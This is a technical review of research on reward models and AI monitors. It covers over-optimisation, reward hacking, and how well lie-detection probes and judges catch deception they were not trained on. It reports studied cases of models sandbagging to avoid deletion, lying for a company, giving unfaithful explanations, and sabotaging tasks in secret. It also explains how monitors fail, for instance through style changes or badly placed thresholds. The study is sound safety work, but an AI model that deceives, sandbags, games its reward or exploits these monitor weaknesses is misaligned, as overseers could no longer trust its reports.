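Its gradient with respect to u is −g(h⁺ − h⁻), where g = σ(u · h⁻ − u · h⁺) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient by a step of size η, so the new weights are

u + ηg(h⁺ − h⁻).

Now take any other response, with activations h. Its score was u · h, and the step changes it by

ηg h · (h⁺ − h⁻).

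A new response's score goes up if its activations line up better with those of the preferred response than with those of the rejected one. Its words affect the score only through these activations. If the base model represents "yes" and "certainly" similarly, what the reward model learns about "yes" also applies to "certainly".

The same kind of step caused the error in the two-feature judge, where length counted nine times as much as truth at s = 3. How an explicit reward model generalises therefore depends on how prominently the base model represents each feature. This is consistent with the experiments by Lovering and colleagues on features that are easy or hard to extract.

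With the activations frozen, training the implicit type instead changes only the layer that predicts the next token, which has a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the preferred response to a prompt is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". A training step moves the weights for "yes" towards the prompt's activations and the weights for "no" away from them. The weights for "certainly" and "nope" don't change, so the model doesn't learn which of those two is better, even if its activations place "certainly" next to "yes".

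Longer responses can make the problem worse. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making one token more likely makes the others less likely, and the most likely alternatives lose the most. These are often words with nearly the same meaning, so training the model to prefer a response that says "sure" can lower the score of a response that says "absolutely".

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem for a simple case. They assume that

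- the activations stay fixed during training,
- every response in the training set is a single token,
- each type of model is capable of fitting the training set perfectly, and
- training uses gradient descent with a small enough step size.

The test set consists of pairs of single-token responses that never appear in the training set. Under these conditions, both types of model eventually rank every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training, regardless of the activations, because the two responses in each pair always have equal implicit rewards and a tie counts as half right. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the widest-margin classifier would.

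The guarantee for the explicit model depends on what the widest-margin rule over the base model's activations tracks. If that rule tracks length, the explicit model will too. The theorem shows that an explicit reward model can use the information about meaning in those activations, but not that it will use the right part of it.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The simplest test of the theory used statements to agree or disagree with. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". Using four small language models, they trained both types of reward model on 80 prompts to prefer the replies that agree. This time training could change the whole network. Both types ranked the original replies perfectly, including on 40 new prompts.

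The researchers then reworded the replies, turning the agreeing ones into sentences like "My response would be certainly" and the disagreeing ones into sentences like "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still scored 1, but the implicit models scored about 0.02, so they preferred the wrong reply almost every time. A model that had learned nothing about the new wording would have scored about 0.5. The far lower score suggests that training had lowered their reward for the new agreeing replies, as the theory allows. The test used only a few short replies, so it shows that the failure can happen, not how common it is.

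A more realistic test used six language models with one to eight billion parameters. In one version, the researchers trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. They tested on new pairs from that dataset, on paraphrases and French and Spanish translations of those new pairs, and on mathematics and programming. In the other, they trained on 1,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, and chat and programming were the new subjects.

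| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, different source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and programming | 50.5% | 51.7% |

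The explicit models did better whenever the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. The gap was largest on mathematics problems from a different source, where the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit ones were close to chance. The explicit models still lost about nine points on paraphrased and translated chat.

The explicit models' advantage disappeared or reversed when the subject changed. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points better than the explicit ones on mathematics and programming. After training on mathematics, neither type did better than chance on chat, but the implicit models scored 74% on programming and the explicit ones 60%. The theory explains why explicit models should have no special advantage on a new subject, but not why implicit models should be ahead, which Razin and colleagues leave open.

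They also tested a third type of reward model, which asks the language model whether a response is correct and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. It gave much the same results as the explicit type. Many monitors also work by asking a language model a question about a transcript, so this result is relevant to them.

### Must an implicit reward model be able to write good answers?

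An earlier explanation for the gap was that implicit reward models may do badly because they have to learn a harder task. An implicit reward model raises the score of a good response by becoming more likely to write it, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank correct answers above incorrect ones even if it is very unlikely to write a correct answer. The implicit reward depends on the ratio between the answer's probability after training and its probability before, so an improbable answer can still get a high score. Suppose the model would originally have written a particular correct proof once in a trillion attempts. If training doubles that chance, and does the same for every other correct answer but for no incorrect one, the model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, though it would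 still almost never write a correct proof.

They confirmed this with a puzzle about networks of ten points, where the task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is very hard in large networks. The researchers trained both types of reward model on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%. When the researchers asked the implicit model to produce routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

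Two smaller differences between the types do not explain the gap either. An implicit model's score depends on the activations at every token of the response, while an explicit model normally uses only those at the end. The implicit score also involves a comparison with the starting model. Razin and colleagues trained explicit models that used every token and implicit models without the comparison, and the gap remained. The dependence on exact tokens is therefore the best available explanation for the failures on reworded text. The two types had the same base model and data, so the bias in this case comes from the formula for the score.

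Results for new subjects are less settled because the two sets of experiments conflict. Lin and colleagues also trained a small Gemma model on UltraFeedback and tested it on a benchmark of mathematical and programming problems. Their explicit version scored 83% and their implicit version 72%. Razin and colleagues found the opposite ranking with the same training dataset and test questions from the same benchmark. When Lin and colleagues trained on a different chat dataset, the implicit version scored higher, 74% to 62%. They used roughly 100,000 examples from UltraFeedback and Razin and colleagues used 2,000, which might explain some of the conflict, but nobody has checked. A developer who expects users to phrase familiar requests in new ways has good reason to choose an explicit reward model. If the reward model will face new subjects, the developer would have to train both types and test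 them on those subjects.

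## What happens when another model is trained to please the reward model?

Training a policy against a reward model can turn the reward model's rare errors into common ones. Developers choose which new subjects and phrasings to test, but not which responses the policy learns to write.

### How selection makes rare errors common

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model involves no training. In best-of-n sampling, a policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than every good response. The chance that none of the n responses is of this kind is 0.999^n, so best-of-n picks a bad response with probability

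1 − 0.999^n.

This probability is 0.1% for a single response, 1% for n = 10, about 10% for n = 100, 63% for n = 1,000 and over 99% for n = 5,000.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect this fault. Only 0.2% of random response pairs include an overrated response, so the fault can lower accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The reward model's own scores would not reveal it either. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the response best-of-n picks outscores a random one with probability n/(n + 1), or 99.9% at n = 1,000, whether or not the chosen response is good.

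Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They describe four ways true quality can change as stronger optimisation raises the reward model's scores: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

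Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect, because the ideal policy weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the overrated response in 1,000 scores 10 and all the others score 0. The policy writes overrated responses 0.7% of the time with a strong penalty of β = 5, 13% of the time at β = 2, and 96% of the time at β = 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for the true quality lost by optimising an imperfect reward model. Each response's error enters the formula as e^(error/β), so weakening the penalty magnifies errors exponentially.

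Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

Preference data seldom include a response that the original model writes once in a million attempts, and best-of-n sampling would rarely find one. Reinforcement learning can make such a response common over many small updates, because each update starts from the policy that the previous one produced.

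### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90% of them. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

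The gold score usually rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment, and the starting policy scores zero. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, the peak is at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best n would be about 1,400, and sampling more responses than that would make the results worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

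Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality by themselves. Suppose the score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A response that scores four points above average then has an expected quality two points above average, and one that scores six points above has an expected quality three points above. Quality rises half as fast as the score, but it keeps rising. It falls only if the relation between score and quality changes as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, although extra length eventually stops helping.

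Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they were less prone to over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

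The gold model is a reward model, so these experiments do not measure any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. The gold and proxy models may also share errors, since they all used the GPT-3 architecture.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from rubrics (lists of marking criteria). In one run on medical questions, the gold score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

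Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the highest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) ),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to four billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%.

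The experiments clearly rule out gains proportional to M or its square root. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The theory also assumes that comparing two responses provides no information about any others. Real reward models generalise to new responses, and the researchers tested theirs on new prompts, so the formula's close fit is surprising.

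### Reward models that agree until a policy exploits one of them

Gao and colleagues used a larger model to detect the proxy's errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead compared reward models that were equally good on familiar data. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and writing summaries that agree with their source.

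The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, three billion parameters, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used each model to pick the best of n outputs and had the other models score its choices. Every model rated its own choices higher than the others did. Models from the same pretraining run gave ratings closer to its own, while models from other runs rated its choices much lower. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 outputs more than half the time, and these differences persisted in larger models.

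As a policy was trained with reinforcement learning against one reward model, different reward models' rankings of its outputs became even less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This is underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, but here training the policy also makes the cases that expose it more common.

One remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble. In the example above, suppose five reward models each overrate one response in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If the ensemble uses the median score, a bad response gets too high a score only if at least three models overrate it, which happens for about one response in 100 million. At n = 1,000, the chance of picking a bad response falls from 63% to about one in 100,000. If all five models overrate the same responses, the chance stays at 63%.

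Ensembles of five real models helped much less than ensembles of independent models would. On Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues found that a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with an ensemble that differed in the pretraining seed. Pretraining is expensive, so the better ensemble costs far more to build. The larger reward model had trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking, and a separate language model with no access to that data found more cases in which reinforcement learning lowered quality.

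The researchers also found errors that every member of an ensemble shared:

- When they trained a policy to give helpful replies, the share of replies in list form rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts.
- Summaries trained for factual agreement became shorter and left out numbers. A summary without numbers can't get any numbers wrong.

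The ensembles could not flag these outputs as uncertain because their members agreed about them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score performs more and more like one trained on the average of all the reward models that the same procedure could produce. Averaging therefore removes independent errors but not those common to the whole procedure. Members built on different base models might share fewer errors, but the T5 experiments did not test this.

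### When does a small error guarantee a good policy?

Regret is how much worse the policy that optimisation produces is, in true quality, than a good policy it could have produced. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025, as Lamparth and colleagues report, that limiting a reward model's expected error doesn't in general guarantee low regret. This is because developers measure the average error on one set of responses, and the policy then writes a different set.

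A short calculation shows when a guarantee is possible. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores on the starting model's responses. To find the average error on the new policy's responses, we can weight each error by how much likelier the new policy has made that response, π/π₀. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, then gives

average error under the new policy ≤ ε√C,

where C is the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's responses. If the new policy has not made any response more than twice as likely, C is at most 2, and the average error is at most 1.41ε.

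Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except one in 1,000, which is worth 0 but scores 1. Then ε² is 0.001 and ε is about 0.03. If a policy at most doubles the probability of any response, its average error is at most 0.045. A policy that writes only the overrated responses makes them 1,000 times as likely, so C is 1,000 and the limit on its average error is 1. Its error reaches that limit, the worst possible, even though the reward model scored 99.9% of the original responses correctly.

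Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a better optimiser cannot avoid the problem entirely. For any method that chooses responses using the reward model, there are cases in which its regret is at least ¼ε√C, where C is large if the starting model rarely writes the responses that a good policy would. With C = 1,000 and ε² = 0.001, this lower bound is a quarter of the quality scale.

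The same work also finds that best-of-n can come close to the best achievable result if the reward model's error is small, the starting model already writes good responses often enough, and developers choose n well. This guarantee no longer holds if n is too large. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of several language models first rose and then fell as n increased.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound how much true quality can be lost in training with a fixed KL penalty of strength β. The loss is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error times a constant that depends on β. If scores run from −1 to 1, part of that constant can reach about 7 at β = 1 and about five billion at β = 0.1. The bound is therefore useful only when the penalty is strong or the reward model is almost perfect.

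Developers usually measure how accurately a reward model ranks responses, rather than the errors in its scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reward models for reasoning, reports that this accuracy often predicts performance in best-of-n or reinforcement learning poorly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, produced the weakest policy.

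### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

When developers notice that a policy is earning reward by writing longer responses, they can subtract a length penalty from the reward. The policy may then stop exploiting length and exploit a related feature instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

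| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have judged the penalty a success. The policy probably became more confident because hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, and it does not show that the extra confidence caused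 the loss of accuracy.

A policy can become more confident even if the reward for confidence stays the same. For example, suppose length and confidence both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in the starting policy, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedged answers are longer. The reward is length plus confidence, and β is 1. Under the ideal policy, each feature's average moves by its own weight in the reward plus the correlation times the other feature's weight, so both rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developers remove length from the reward, average length falls by 0.5 relative to the starting policy, and average confidence rises by 1 instead of 0.5 because longer answers, which tend to be hedged, no longer earn extra reward.

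Tests on a fixed set of responses can miss such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases with the same test set, reward model, correction and true quality scores, but different starting policies. In the first, the correction succeeds. In the second, it improves quality but strengthens another bias. In the third, it strengthens another bias without improving quality, and in the fourth, it overcorrects and lowers quality. Every score computed from the test set is the same in all four cases, including scores that use the true quality of each response.

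They also re-tested a published method for removing length bias, using five reward models. On a set of chatbot prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations were calculated across responses to different prompts, but best-of-n chooses between responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses.

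Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had worked without strengthening another bias. Twelve found that the resulting policy improved, but they did not measure all the other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and true quality of their outputs. Someone has to judge true quality without relying on the reward model, so each correction requires new labels on the kinds of response that the original data lacked.

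## Do monitors catch kinds of misconduct they were not trained on?

Monitors often miss kinds of misconduct they were not trained on, even when they catch nearly every new case of the kinds they were trained on. Most of the evidence comes from lie detection. Researchers usually count a model's statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. That definition covers both a false excuse and a deliberate mistake in a chess puzzle, so a monitor that had learned it should catch both.

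### Training on half the lies

Earlier detectors trained on one kind of lie failed on others. One possible reason was that the models under test had not produced the training lies themselves, so the detectors may have learned the wrong features. Hopkins and colleagues tested this explanation by collecting lies that models produced themselves, about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model gave a worse answer to a chess puzzle after reading that too high a rating would lead to its deletion. In another, a model acting as a drug company's spokesperson blamed a recall on packaging, although the company was worried about contamination. In a third, a model chose an answer because it had a star next to it, then justified the choice without mentioning the star.

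Fine-tuning Gemma models on half of the lie types raised their AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the half left out of training, AUROC levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than the same models achieved with written instructions alone. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples. Neither longer training nor combining more types of lie closed the gap. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple instructions and no fine-tuning.

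Detectors were better at catching a new type of lie when it superficially resembled the lies they were trained on. Training a detector on one kind of false claim of inability helped it catch models that deliberately played bad chess moves. Training on factual lies did not help detectors catch lies told while playing a role. Detectors trained on other types of lies almost never caught sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

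### Were they all lies?

The labels may be part of the problem. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. But they give three reasons why a contradiction is not always a lie.

In the setting with the star, the process that writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose its answer. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason, not hiding the real one, and training could not teach it to report a fact it can't access. Consistent with this, models were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than whether they themselves had. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user against the model's own stated belief, may be a reflex, since an unsure model might change its answer because of the wording, without planning to mislead anyone.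 In one sycophancy setting, 46% of the labels changed when GPT-5 rechecked them. A model that plays a spokesperson may believe what it says while it plays the part.

In a small check, GPT-5's verdicts matched a human annotator's on all ten sycophancy examples, but on only seven of ten unfaithful explanations and six of ten cases from games.

Faulty test labels could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Suppose that every case labelled honest really is honest, but a quarter of the cases labelled as lies are honest too. A perfect lie detector would rank the real lies above the honest cases every time and the mislabelled ones above them half the time, so its AUROC would be

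0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

The score would fall to 0.72 only if more than half of the supposed lies were honest. Faulty labels also cause problems in training. If the examples labelled as sycophantic lies all agree with the user, a detector can score 0.95 on new ones by detecting agreement rather than dishonesty.

### Lies that come from training

*Did you lie?*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar labelling problem in model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may say so by reflex. The paper surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

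They therefore trained 13 of their own, starting from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters that write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. One organism secretly assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but says no when the user asks whether it knows their gender. Others invent academic citations or underperform on mathematics questions in English. To check that the beliefs were more than memorised phrases, they tested some of the organisms on new tasks where the belief would be relevant. The underperforming models mentioned their underperformance in their reasoning on 94% of new mathematics questions.

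The researchers also built a larger test from prompted lies. They gave models trivia questions that the models could answer, along with one of 64 instructions to lie or one of 64 instructions to be honest. They tried four detectors on both kinds of lie:

- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the whole conversation and the model's reasoning, but not the instructions to lie.
- The Apollo probe was a version of the one that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues developed in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). It learns to tell apart activations from a model told to be honest and a model told to be deceptive.
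- The "Did you lie?" probe read the activations at the model's answer to that question.
- A fourth detector asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the conversation and classified it by how strongly it leaned towards yes or no on each.

On prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Across 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. But the three detectors that did not read the chain of thought did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing gives 0.5.

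| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so it kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers. Much of its failure came from a badly placed threshold. The researchers had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers, which did not suit the organisms. A threshold problem also affected the original result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of lies with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. The UK researchers found an error in the released code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered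 the figure to 73.2%.

The detectors failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed a model to conceal what it assumed about the user's gender, instead of training it to, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so this style of lie was enough to make them fail. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same prompted lies, so its failure on the organisms probably came from the fine-tuning that created them.

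The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, but the design of the test favoured it. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The UK researchers did this by reading the chain of thought, and they discarded any conversation in which the reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. Every lie in the test therefore came with written evidence that the judge could read. The score is good evidence about lies that are visible in a model's reasoning, but almost no evidence about other lies.

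### Scores that run backwards

A monitor that has learned nothing useful about a new kind of lie should have an AUROC near 0.5. Several probes have scored well below that, which means they usually rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) tested an Apollo-type probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The probe's AUROC was only 0.374 on one set, in which models contradicted known facts under pressure. Probes trained on part of a test set and evaluated on the rest scored at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets, so the activations did contain the necessary information.

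A more extreme example comes from a test posted on an online forum, which used five models with one to nine billion parameters. Probes had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on new cases from the dataset they had trained on, but 0.468 across 30 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing dialogues had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging. At an AUROC of 0.2, a probe rates an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie four times out of five. Reversing the probe's verdicts would raise its AUROC to 0.8, but a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know to reverse them.

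One would expect reversal from a proxy rule. In the two-feature example, the rule "approve if long" got every unlabelled answer wrong. The role-playing data was free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data was multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned something about format. The test did not establish which feature they used.

The research group EleutherAI found the same problem with larger models. In July 2026, it took part in a competition where 19 teams built lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. All five linear probes it tested gave significantly reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

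Its best method relied mainly on a nine-billion-parameter language model that read the text. This judge answered the user's question from its own knowledge, split the suspect reply into separate factual claims, and decided whether any of them was false or misleading. Its average AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.758 for a simple prompted judge. Adding information from inside the suspect model, some of it from a probe, raised the average to 0.945. The simple judge scored 0.961 on one of the competition's two validation datasets but between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other, so a text judge's success on one set of lies also did not reliably predict its success on another.

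This method is close to fact-checking. It works when the lie is a false claim and the judge knows the truth, as was the case for most of the competition's lies. It would be less useful when the suspect model knows more than the judge, or when an AI agent misleads its user by leaving something out of a report. As EleutherAI points out, such omissions are also hard to label, so benchmarks contain few of them.

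### Is narrow training data to blame?

These failures could mean that models represent different kinds of lie in unrelated ways, in which case no single probe would catch them all. Alternatively, models may represent something common to all lies, but other, more prominent features may also distinguish lies from truthful statements in the usual training data. Because probes tend to learn features that are easy to extract, they would then often learn one of those instead.

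The second explanation seems right for changes of style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes for Gemma 3 models had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plainly worded answers. When the models wrote in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and Shakespeare, the average AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the probe's score on the other four to 0.983. The same change raised the score for a smaller model from 0.759 to 0.979, so the probes no longer did worse on the larger model.

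Failures on new kinds of deception were harder to fix. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probes also transferred poorly between simple false answers, role-playing and contradictions of the model's own beliefs. One possible reason is that each kind of deception is easiest to detect at a different layer, but AUROC gaps of about 0.34 and 0.43 remained for the two largest models after allowing for this. The labels were also doubtful, because models told to lie sometimes answered correctly. In the main dataset, between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been true, and a probe that ranks true answers as deceptive is detecting the instruction to lie rather than an actual lie.

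The standard training data for a deception probe pairs the same factual statement with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive. Only the instruction differs, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five probes trained this way. Four of them scored above 0.95 on a test set where the instruction again separates honest from deceptive cases. On role-playing scenarios, where the deception is in the reply itself, the best of the five scored 0.706. The original Apollo probe had scored 0.964 on those scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter model, so the size of the monitored model may matter as well.

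Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the instructions matter by training 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of factual statements, and 0.6% for the choice of which words to read. They then trained specialised probes using instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. On each of the ten test sets, at least one specialised probe did better than the general one. On the set where the general probe had scored 0.374, the probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697.

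They conclude that developers should build separate probes for the kinds of deception they fear most. But they chose the best probe for each test set after seeing the results on it, which makes the improvement look larger than a developer could expect in practice. Separate probes also give little help with kinds of deception that nobody has thought of.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) gives evidence that a more general signal of deception exists. The researchers split the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A probe that used only a small, well-chosen subset of these components did nearly as well on three unfamiliar datasets as probes trained on those datasets. The activations from the original training data therefore already contained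 the information needed for the new cases. The components that an ordinary probe relied on most seemed to encode surface features of its training data.

A developer who faces an unknown kind of lie would not know which components to keep. The researchers had a language model compare the examples that activated each component most and least, and judge whether the difference looked like a general form of deception. Using the highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best possible subset of components on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

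Other studies also suggest that training data affects what probes detect, but they don't show that varied data is enough to make probes generalise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny facts, and treats the composition of the training data as the main difference between the probes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to standard training data. The choice of lies substantially changed which deceptions the probes could detect, while more complex probes helped only in some cases. However, Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from combining lie types. When the UK researchers trained the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

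### A much larger training set

The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS*, by researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. They avoided much of the labelling problem by training on falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript alone, without investigating what a particular model believes. For example, a tool might report that a test failed, and the model might then tell the user that it passed. The researchers estimate that only 0.74% of their 163,016 labels are wrong.

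About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label depends on whether the reply to that question is false. A "yes" is false if the first answer was a lie, and a "no" is false if it was honest. The dataset includes all four combinations of first answer and reply. If they are equally common, some of the easiest proxy rules, such as those that use only the first answer or only the word "yes", are right half the time, so the probe has to combine the two.

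The researchers then tested the probes on sabotage by AI agents, which is very different from most of the training data. The agents worked on ordinary computer tasks, and some were also told to carry out a secret side task. After each action, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "no" and "yes". This let the probe detect sabotage by detecting a lie about it. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. When set to flag 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for one large agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the later steps in sabotage runs than a large language model did.

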